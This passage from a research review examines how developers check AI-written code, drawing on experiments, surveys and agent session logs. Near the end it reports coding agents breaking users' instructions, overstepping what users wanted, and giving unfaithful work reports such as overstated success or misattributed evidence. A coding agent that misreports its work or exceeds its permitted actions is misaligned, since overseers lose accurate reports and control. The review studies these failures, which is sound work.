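Suppose the lists are `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps both 1s, so it produces `[1, 1]` as the expected result and fails. The `count` at the end measures how often a number appears in the result, not in the first list, although it looks like a check for duplicates. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

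The functions differed a great deal:

| What the function does | Recognised the correct assertion | Recognised the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the elements two lists have in common | 92% | 10% |
| Checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together | 77% | 18% |
| Checks whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the other two | 82% | 75% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18% | 82% |

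Each figure is based on only a dozen or so answers, but most people rejected both the correct and the incorrect assertion for the bracket function, so people don't simply accept whatever they see. The researchers chose the first, second and fourth functions for a follow-up because those had the largest gaps between the two figures, so the table makes the judgements look more erratic than they were on average.

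In the follow-up, ten more participants thought aloud as they worked. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually tested it with a counterexample, often to confirm an earlier suspicion. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Assertions were easiest to judge when participants could match each part with the description. For example, the sum function's incorrect assertion left out the requirement that all three numbers be whole.

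Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to test explanations and expected good ones to help. Each assertion had either no comment or one of four kinds of AI-written comment, ranging from exact to wrong. Even exact comments didn't make people significantly more accurate. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required led to more mistakes than exact ones, and people who read them felt more confident than people who read no comment. A developer who asks an assistant to explain its code may therefore feel more confident without checking it any better.

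The gap between correct and incorrect assertions was an unexpected finding, so it would be good for another team to replicate it. Judging one dense line also differs from reviewing a whole code change. But the task is small enough that most reviewers would expect to do it well, and more experienced programmers did no better than the rest.

### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

The kernel developers Kroah-Hartman and Rostedt said they review a patch differently if they know AI helped write it. Two experiments tested whether an AI label has this effect, using the same code with and without the label.

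In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI assistants were widely available, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented assistant, CodeForgeAI. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The same passages were labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others.

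Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled code. The difference was negligible for passages they could read quickly, but they spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage. The researchers also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading. The label did not affect the length of the jumps. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but they seem only to have read it for longer.

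More time may still help reviewers find bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Khojah and colleagues also planted bugs in their own files, but only to make the reviews realistic, and didn't record how many each reviewer found.

The prompt may have been the most useful part of the label. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said they used it. Some treated it as documentation, and others compared it with the code to check whether the assistant had done what it was asked. This supports the kernel guideline that contributors can include their prompts, because a reviewer otherwise has to guess what the author wanted.

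Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four code changes in late 2025. The description of each change said either that AI had helped generate the code or that it hadn't. The engineers gave the code and its author about the same ratings either way, and left about as many comments.

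Earlier studies had found that reviewers penalised people who used AI. In one, at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used it as 9% less competent, but almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used it to write code, so the label probably matters less as reviewers get used to AI. Many of the Microsoft reviewers may also have overlooked the label, though some did notice it. When they left written feedback, they mentioned AI in 12% of the reviews with the AI label and 3% of those without it.

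The author's stated seniority did change the ratings. Each author appeared as either a junior or a principal engineer, and reviewers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it came from a principal engineer. The effect was small, but it resembles what happened with Levin's patch, where Rostedt trusted a deletion because of the name on it. When a senior developer submits an assistant's code, reviewers may give it some of the trust they would give the developer's own work.

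Three of the four pieces of code contained bugs, eight in all. Some participants left no comments even on the code with bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review. Butler and colleagues don't report how many of the bugs people found. Neither experiment therefore shows whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they know that AI wrote the code, which is the question that matters most for the kernel's tag.

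### Experienced developers on real projects

METR's 2025 trial came much closer to everyday work. It involved 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

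The tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) contrasts this slowdown with an earlier experiment in which people finished a task much faster with GitHub's Copilot.

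Developers in the METR trial accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings that METR examined, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the assistant's output. They knew their projects well and had high standards. If people always checked code this way, the comparison with a linter would be fairly safe, but the assistant would save less time, or none.

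METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, suggests the slowdown didn't last. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the true benefit was probably larger and decided to change the experiment's design. The newer assistants' code may need fewer corrections, or developers may check it less, and an estimate of total time can't separate these explanations.

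If people check too little, the harm may appear only later, when someone else has to change the code. Markus Borg and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. Other developers then extended that code without AI.

Developers who used AI in the first stage finished about 30% sooner. The developers in the second stage took about the same time, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI. This is good evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally harder to maintain, at least when professionals have worked on it. But the application was small, and each program went through only one further round of changes. The trial also didn't test what happens when nobody has read the code.

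### Learning to check

Rejecting more than half of an assistant's suggestions takes skill, and developers have mostly acquired it by writing and debugging code themselves. In a trial at Anthropic, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied whether using AI hinders this learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

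The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill people most need for checking an assistant's work. The group with the assistant finished slightly sooner, but the difference wasn't significant. One reason for the gap in scores may be that the group without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them.

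Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who pasted in code it had written generally did badly, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code, did much better. But the groups were small, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, the more curious people may have learned more anyway.

The trial measured what people had learned about a new library within about an hour. It doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have, or that the juniors wouldn't have caught up later. But the result is a problem for teams that expect junior developers to check AI-written code in unfamiliar parts of a project, because using the assistant may keep them from learning enough to check it.

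### The cost of checking

People who accept an assistant's mistakes may have reasonably judged that checking isn't worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants. None of the experiments involved code. In most of them, people had to find the exit of a maze, and an AI suggested an answer that was sometimes wrong.

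People accepted more wrong answers when the maze was hard. An explanation reduced the number they accepted if it made the answer much easier to check, for example by highlighting a path they could follow by eye. It made little difference when the maze was easy, or when the explanation took as much effort to read as the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a larger bonus for being right.

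In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and people who wrongly accepted one took 97. An exact comment didn't help, since it gave people more to read without making the assertion easier to test. Assertions that people could match with the description part by part were easy to check, and people judged them well. Perry's participants could find out in seconds whether their code ran, but they would have had to study a library's documentation to find out whether it was secure.

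So a team that wants better checking can try to make checking easier instead of telling people to be careful. In the exam example, an assistant that returned `countPasses` with a table of inputs and results, including a score of exactly 50, would let a reviewer spot a wrong boundary quickly. O'Brien and colleagues describe other approaches. Making people work on a problem before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance, but takes more effort. Marking the parts of a program that probably contain errors can draw programmers' attention to them. Some commercial products mark the fragments to which the model gave a low probability, but in one study this had no effect.

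The account also predicts trouble as assistants produce more code, since reading it all takes more effort while the benefit of reading each line falls. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of the developers surveyed agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents wrote. However, the maze experiments differ greatly from software work. A person who skips a maze loses a small bonus. Skipping a code review may cause a failure months later that someone else has to deal with. Developers who don't have to deal with such failures themselves have even less reason to check than the people in the experiments.

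### From short tasks to production

The models in these experiments range from Codex to Gemini, and current ones are far better. Their error rates are now mostly out of date, as the change in SQL injection between 2022 and 2026 shows. People's ability to notice mistakes probably changes more slowly than models do. But as models improve, the remaining mistakes may be of different kinds, such as the code peralice found that was tuned to a test's own data. Those could be harder to notice than a missing check on the length of a name.

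The experimental conditions also differ from ordinary work in ways that could make people look better or worse at checking code. Khojah's reviewers had no tests to run, and nobody in these review experiments could ask the author a question. Jarmak points out that reviewers may seem ineffective because the interface doesn't show them the evidence they need. Participants typically received a fixed payment or a chance to win a gift card, and no users would be harmed if they missed something. But they reviewed only a few short pieces of code and knew that researchers would look at their answers, whereas a maintainer may have dozens of large changes waiting and other work to do.

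Mistakes were also much more common than they should be in production. Half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions were wrong. If only 50 out of 1,000 were wrong and people judged them as they did in the experiment, they would catch about 25 of the mistakes and miss the rest. They would also reject about 248 correct assertions, so only one rejection in 11 would be justified. If a better model got only 10 wrong, about 5 mistakes would get through, but only one rejection in 53 would be justified. Reviewers who learned that their doubts were nearly always wrong might well stop acting on them, just as Google's engineers stopped acting on FindBugs warnings.

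## What developers say they check

Unlike most experiments, surveys can cover real projects and deadlines, but the answers depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit.

### Developers who work with agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 people who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma recruited 124 of them through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half of the respondents used agents every day. The table shows what they reported doing.

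| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |
| Require approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require extra human review for high-risk changes | 50% |
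| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

That leaves 44% who didn't report inspecting diffs, though some of them may read the finished files instead.

In answer to another question, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them. Since 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, at least 42 of the 203 must have given both answers. They were either reviewing line by line despite thinking it couldn't keep up, or reviewing carefully in some other way.

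Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. 46% worried about having to answer for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. One developer complained that AI added so many lines per change that it made more work than it saved. The developer wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Lyude Paul had warned kernel developers about the same pressure.

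### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The researchers also asked how often people approved seven kinds of agent action without looking closely, including running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading secrets such as passwords. Overall, 64% said they often did this for at least one kind. The share was highest for letting the agent use the internet or connected services (36%) and lowest for letting it read secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

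People who reviewed code carefully were not much stricter about approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

The 61% may overstate how lax developers are, because it includes people who are lax about only one kind of action. A developer who has watched an agent open the same documentation site 50 times can reasonably approve the next request without studying it. The 21% for sensitive files is harder to excuse, because a leaked password doesn't show up in the diff that the developer later reads carefully. The survey didn't cover actions that developers approve in advance through an agent's settings, so that the agent never asks about them.

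People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without checking them in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve an action.

Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful checking. Of the 147 respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the 46 who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and face more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, which could cause injury or other serious harm if they failed, also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six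 of the seven kinds of action. One survey isn't enough to explain why, but these results give little reason to expect that developers will automatically check more when more is at stake.

### 96% and 48%

The best-known figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025 the company surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the past year. It reported that 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code and only 48% always checked it before committing.

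Sonar asked developers how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it." The 48% are those who completely agreed, and another 27% somewhat agreed. ITPro reported that fewer than half of developers reviewed such code before committing it, and took this to mean that they were "failing to take steps to verify" code they didn't trust. But a developer who reads 19 changes out of 20, or skips only renamed variables, can't honestly claim always to check.

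The 96% figure is the share of respondents who did not completely agree with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". Many careful programmers wouldn't completely agree with that about their own code, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% think AI-written code is bad.

The two figures are therefore compatible, but there is still a gap between trust and checking. If 52% didn't completely agree that they always check the code, and at most 4% of respondents fully trust it, then at least 48% neither fully trust it nor completely agree that they always check it. Many of them may be making a sensible choice, such as committing a small change unread because they think it is probably right and tests would catch a mistake. We can't tell from the answers how many do this with a change to a colour and how many with a change to a payment system. In the same survey, 58% said their team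 or company used AI for business-critical or mission-critical software.

Developers could also mean different things by "check". Suppose an assistant writes the faulty version of `countPasses`. One developer runs it on the scores 40 and 60, gets the expected answer and commits it. Another compares the condition with the exam's rule and finds the mistake. Both can completely agree that they always check. The statement also covers only checks made before committing, so a developer who reads the code only in the pull request would have to disagree with it.

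Sonar sells SonarQube, a static analyser, and calls it "the essential verification layer for AI code" in the report's final chapter. The company gains if readers conclude that developers don't check enough. But it published the wording of its questions and the full range of answers, so readers can see that the headline figures are less dramatic than they sound. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, a post on Sonar's user forum, thanks the members who took part. People who join a static analysis company's forum probably care more about checking than most developers do, so their answers may make the profession look more careful than it is.

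### Trust in a much larger survey

Developers outside Sonar's survey also distrust AI output. In *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the programming website Stack Overflow described a survey of more than 49,000 developers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% the year before. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. Over the same year, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%.

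Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, summarises developers' attitude as "trust but verify". The trust figures alone don't show that developers verify, since people can distrust a tool and still use its output unread. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, however, participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code.

These figures also predate a large change in how developers work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites Stack Overflow's finding that 31% of developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that found 59% did. Current models are also much better than those of 2025, so developers might trust them more now. The sample may not be representative despite its size, because Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, as Waters notes, so its most active users are more likely to take part. Even simple questions are difficult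 to compare across years. Our World in Data points out that in 2026 Stack Overflow switched from asking about AI tools in people's "development process" to asking about AI tools or agents in their "role at work".

### What teams mean by manual review

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, got a much more reassuring figure than Sonar's when it surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in November 2026. Of these, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

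Developers haven't necessarily become more careful since Sonar's survey a year earlier. "Most or all" is easier to satisfy than "always", and merging comes later than committing, so developers have more chances to check. Respondents also described what developers in their organisation do, which managers may not know in detail.

When asked in a follow-up question how well they understood the code, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Understanding the intent is often enough to reject a bad idea, but it was not enough to catch the deleted marker in Levin's kernel patch. Both Levin and Rostedt knew exactly what the patch was for, and neither noticed the deletion.

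Pull requests have also grown, according to 67% of respondents, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system. Forty-seven percent said their organisation relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from reports of overworked human reviewers. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review, but that it records the defects each engineer introduces and sends an engineer's changes to a human reviewer if they have been shipping risky ones without asking.

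Few companies could tell whether such an arrangement was safe for them. While 30% of respondents said their organisation tracked how much text its AI models processed, only 22% said it tracked escaped defects. Without a count of those defects, a team that has someone approve every change still can't tell whether the approvals keep defects from escaping.

### From writing to supervising

Unlike most surveys, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) followed the same people over time. Vella and Blincoe sent questionnaires to professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both. They recruited through their own networks, online communities and nine companies that agreed to pass on the invitation.

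The engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on each of six tasks, such as designing, writing and reviewing code. For writing code, 82% reported spending less time, and a majority reported the same for most of the other tasks. Over the six months, the balance of their time shifted only modestly from creating code towards checking it.

Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time goes into work missing from their list of tasks, which they call supervisory engineering work. This means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Linters need very little of this because a team chooses the rules once and adjusts them occasionally, while a developer has to direct an assistant again with every request. The engineers consistently felt more productive, though many found it harder to concentrate and found their work more mentally demanding. If tired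 people check less well, feeling productive is a poor guide to how well they are checking.

Estimates of the extra reviewing vary widely. Kerner cites a 2026 survey by the software company BairesDev in which 67% of developers spent more time reviewing AI-written code than a year earlier. *Survey Surfaces Emerging DevOps Bottlenecks in the AI Coding Era* reports on a March 2026 survey of 831 engineers and operations staff by Black Duck, which sells security testing. In that survey, 29% said developers were spending more time reviewing and validating such code instead of writing code. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because BairesDev's figure is a comparison with the previous year, while Black Duck's is about reviewing that has replaced writing code.

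### Researchers who write their own code

Many people who use coding assistants don't work in software companies and have no reviewers or test servers. In July and August 2025, O'Brien and her colleagues surveyed researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States and most at universities. Each respondent described one recent task they had used AI for and answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?"

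O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 usable accounts, of which 53% mentioned running the code, 23% looking at its output and 19% reading the code. A comparison with the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* shows that formal checks were rare.

| Method of checking | Developers using agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 38% | 3% |
| Another person | 21% | 2% |
| Another AI tool | 12% | 0.4% |

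Some of this difference comes from the method. The developers reported their general practices, while the researchers described a single task in their own words and probably left out checks they considered too obvious to mention. But the researchers' other answers also suggest that they check less than the developers do. Only 29% regularly wrote unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual functions, and 34% regularly used code review, with or without AI.

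Running the code is a good check for mistakes that cause an error message, but a poor one when the program finishes and produces the wrong average. Scientists may not notice the wrong result, since they often write programs because they don't know the answer in advance. In debugging tasks, 31 of 88 researchers mentioned no check other than running the code. Some found ways to test for wrong results, including one who made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the code on those. Another researcher admitted that the longer and more complicated the work became, "the less I read it".

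Researchers who reported more kinds of checks were no more confident that they could judge the output. Their confidence correlated mainly with how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task without it. More experienced programmers were also more confident, but they didn't report more checks. So when someone says they are sure the code is right, a colleague can infer little about what they did to check it.

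### Colleagues' code and linter fixes

To test the comparison with linters, someone would have to ask the same developers how often they check an assistant's code, a colleague's code and a linter's automatic fixes. None of these surveys did, although some compared AI-written code with code written by people:

- In Sonar's survey, 38% said AI-written code took more effort to review than their colleagues' code, and 27% said it took less.
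- In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as others. More than half (57%) paid extra attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex.
- In LeadDev's survey, 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones.

Most developers who use agents therefore adjust their review to a change's origin, as Kroah-Hartman does. This conflicts with the tool argument's third step, that reviewers should judge a change without regard to its origin. But more effort doesn't necessarily mean better checking, because the code may just be longer or harder to follow.

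There is even less evidence about linters. The closest figure is from LeadDev, which found that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, but those flags are comments on code, not automatic edits. Sonar found that 57% of the 799 people it asked used static analysis on AI-written code, but that figure doesn't show whether a person checked the static analysis tool's output.

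The missing comparison would affect how to interpret the other figures. If 48% of developers always checked AI-written code but hardly ever looked at the semicolons that ESLint adds, they would be correctly treating an assistant as much riskier than a linter. If only 48% always checked their colleagues' changes too, Sonar's figure would reflect an old problem with code review more than a new one with AI.

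### How far to believe the answers

Developers have reasons to exaggerate their checking, since they know they are supposed to review code and some have signed a statement that they did. They can also misjudge their own work. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and it is harder to judge how closely you read code than how long you took.

Survey answers can also understate checking. A question with a strict word such as "always" puts developers who usually check in the same group as those who don't. Developers may forget tests that a server runs for them, or may not count a quick look at a diff as a review. They may also claim more distrust of AI than they act on, if distrust is the respectable answer among programmers. That alone would widen the gap between trust and checking in Sonar's figures.

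Careless answers are another problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* began with 583 submissions, and the researchers discarded 251 because respondents finished suspiciously fast. Five more came from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. Paying participants attracts some of these submissions, and without screening, they could distort a survey's picture of developers.

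Admissions of poor checking deserve more weight than claims of careful checking, because people have little reason to invent a fault. Half of the agent users admitted approving code they didn't fully understand, and most of LeadDev's respondents admitted missing details. In Sauce Labs' *The enterprise AI code verification crisis* (2026), 66% of 400 executives and engineering leaders admitted compromising on quality or testing standards to meet a release deadline. Sauce Labs sells software testing, and respondents could answer yes after a single lapse, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens. Usage logs can show how often people approve an agent's actions and how long they take, without relying on memory.

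Even when developers accurately report what they check, their answers don't show whether the checking worked. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment could truthfully have said that they examined every assertion, but they missed about half of the incorrect ones.

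## What session logs and code repositories show

Session logs record which actions people approved, when they interrupted an agent and how much of its code they kept. But they don't show whether someone read a request before approving it.

### Approving, skipping and interrupting

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. The agent may have made fewer unwelcome requests, people may have become less careful, or those who refused most often may have switched to other modes.

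Both figures cover only the requests that reach a person, and many users choose to see fewer of them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules, such as one that approves any Python command, were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

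People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed users who signed up after 19 September 2025, when Manual was still the default mode. In the table, a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
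| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third of all interruptions, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But automatic approval alone would cause some increase in interruptions, because users who have turned the prompts off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have worked differently from the start.

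On its public API, which other companies use to run their own agents, Anthropic could see some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Some of those companies may have people review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

A high approval rate could mean that the requests were sound or that nobody read them, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by a user who reads none. The real rate is lower than both, so people must also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they want the agent to take a different approach.

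Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, a much higher rate than for its individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely. They probably do, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In the exam example, setting the pass mark would be a decision about what to do, and choosing between `>` and `>=` would be a decision about how to do it. A user who has settled the pass mark with the agent may feel in control of the work and never look at the operator.

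Better data could distinguish between the two explanations. If people approve long commands as quickly as short ones, they probably aren't reading them. People who often undo actions they approved probably didn't understand them. The most direct test is to show people requests known to be dangerous and count how many they refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

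Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It allowed only six that people refused, so requiring approval from both the model and the person would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

When these testers approved a command, they usually hadn't read it or hadn't understood it. Developers working on their own projects might do better, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. But the stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so repetition probably explains why the testers caught fewer commands after many prompts.

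Anthropic ran the test to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. In an earlier, more cautious article, it reported that auto mode let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The test with the paid testers suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

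Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own modes, and those working on live systems, where more can go wrong, may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

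Permission prompts far exceed Google's 10% limit on static analyser warnings that developers don't act on during code review, if approving a request counts as taking no action. The comparison isn't exact, since a prompt is a request for permission instead of a report of a defect, and refusing one request could prevent the loss of a database.

### Objecting to the results

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers made public, drawn from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a program from the company Entire that records each session and links it to the resulting commits, so the researchers could work out which lines the agent had written. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding. In 25%, people wrote all of it and used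 the agent for other things, such as explaining code.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns in Claude Code sessions. After about 46% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. They did so almost as often in vibe coding, where the agent writes all the code, as in other sessions.

Users also threw away a lot of code. Only 59% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit. The share was 65% in vibe coding and 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. As with approval rates, the higher figure has two possible explanations, both of which the researchers mention. The agent's code may have been better, or the users may have examined it less.

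People can object to a result without having read the code, for example when they open the program and a button doesn't work. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that people using AI tend to check this way. They recorded 76 people, most of them recruited from university courses, as they spent up to 25 minutes on a programming task. The participants then watched their own recordings, divided them into intervals and labelled what they had been doing.

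People who used AI labelled about 10 percentage points more of their intervals as running code, and about 15 points fewer as reading and understanding, than people who worked without it. They also spent more intervals evaluating suggestions. Of the 62 people with AI, 32 reached the end of their task but only 10 had every part right, so running the code was evidently not enough for the other 22.

None of the 14 people without AI finished, so AI seems to have helped people get further. But Wu and colleagues put people who seldom used AI for programming in the group without it, so the groups may also have differed in skill and habits. The time limit would also have discouraged reading.

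Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what people object to. They used a language model to search 20,574 public sessions, including those in an earlier version of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 cases in which a developer had objected to something the agent did. A case could involve several problems:

| Problem | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction or restriction | 38% |
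| It misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It gave an inaccurate account of its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |

In about 90% of the cases, the only harm was lost effort and trust, and just 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. Where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent corrected it after the developer objected 91% of the time, and noticed and corrected it unprompted only 3% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that agents are safe by themselves, because developers' attention kept the damage small.

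These results show that developers catch many mistakes, but not what share they catch. The researchers counted a problem only if somebody objected to it, so a wrong comparison that nobody noticed would not be counted. Faulty code may also be more common than the table suggests, because a developer can fix a small error in the editor without mentioning it to the agent.

Knowing the subject seems to help people steer an agent. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. The way expertise was measured may explain part of this link, because the model judged it partly by what the user asked Claude to verify. Working in software mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by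 people in software jobs ended in this kind of success, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

All the public collections are also limited because people who publish their sessions are unusual. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat, for example, come from Entire's own code repository. Sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything may be missing.

### The agent's account of its work

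An agent usually finishes with a short report of what it changed and tested, and a reviewer in a hurry may read that report instead of the diff. The report can list tests that the agent never ran. A linter's report can also be wrong, but it doesn't contain this kind of error.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied unfaithful reports in SWE-chat, meaning those that make a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results. They collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 claims into four kinds, with some claims belonging to more than one.

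| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but two controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | It blamed one audio component for a silent player without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | It called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one |

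Agents rarely made up work. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. More often, the agent had done real work but overstated what it had achieved. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. A reviewer who only confirmed that the tests had passed would have missed the mistake.

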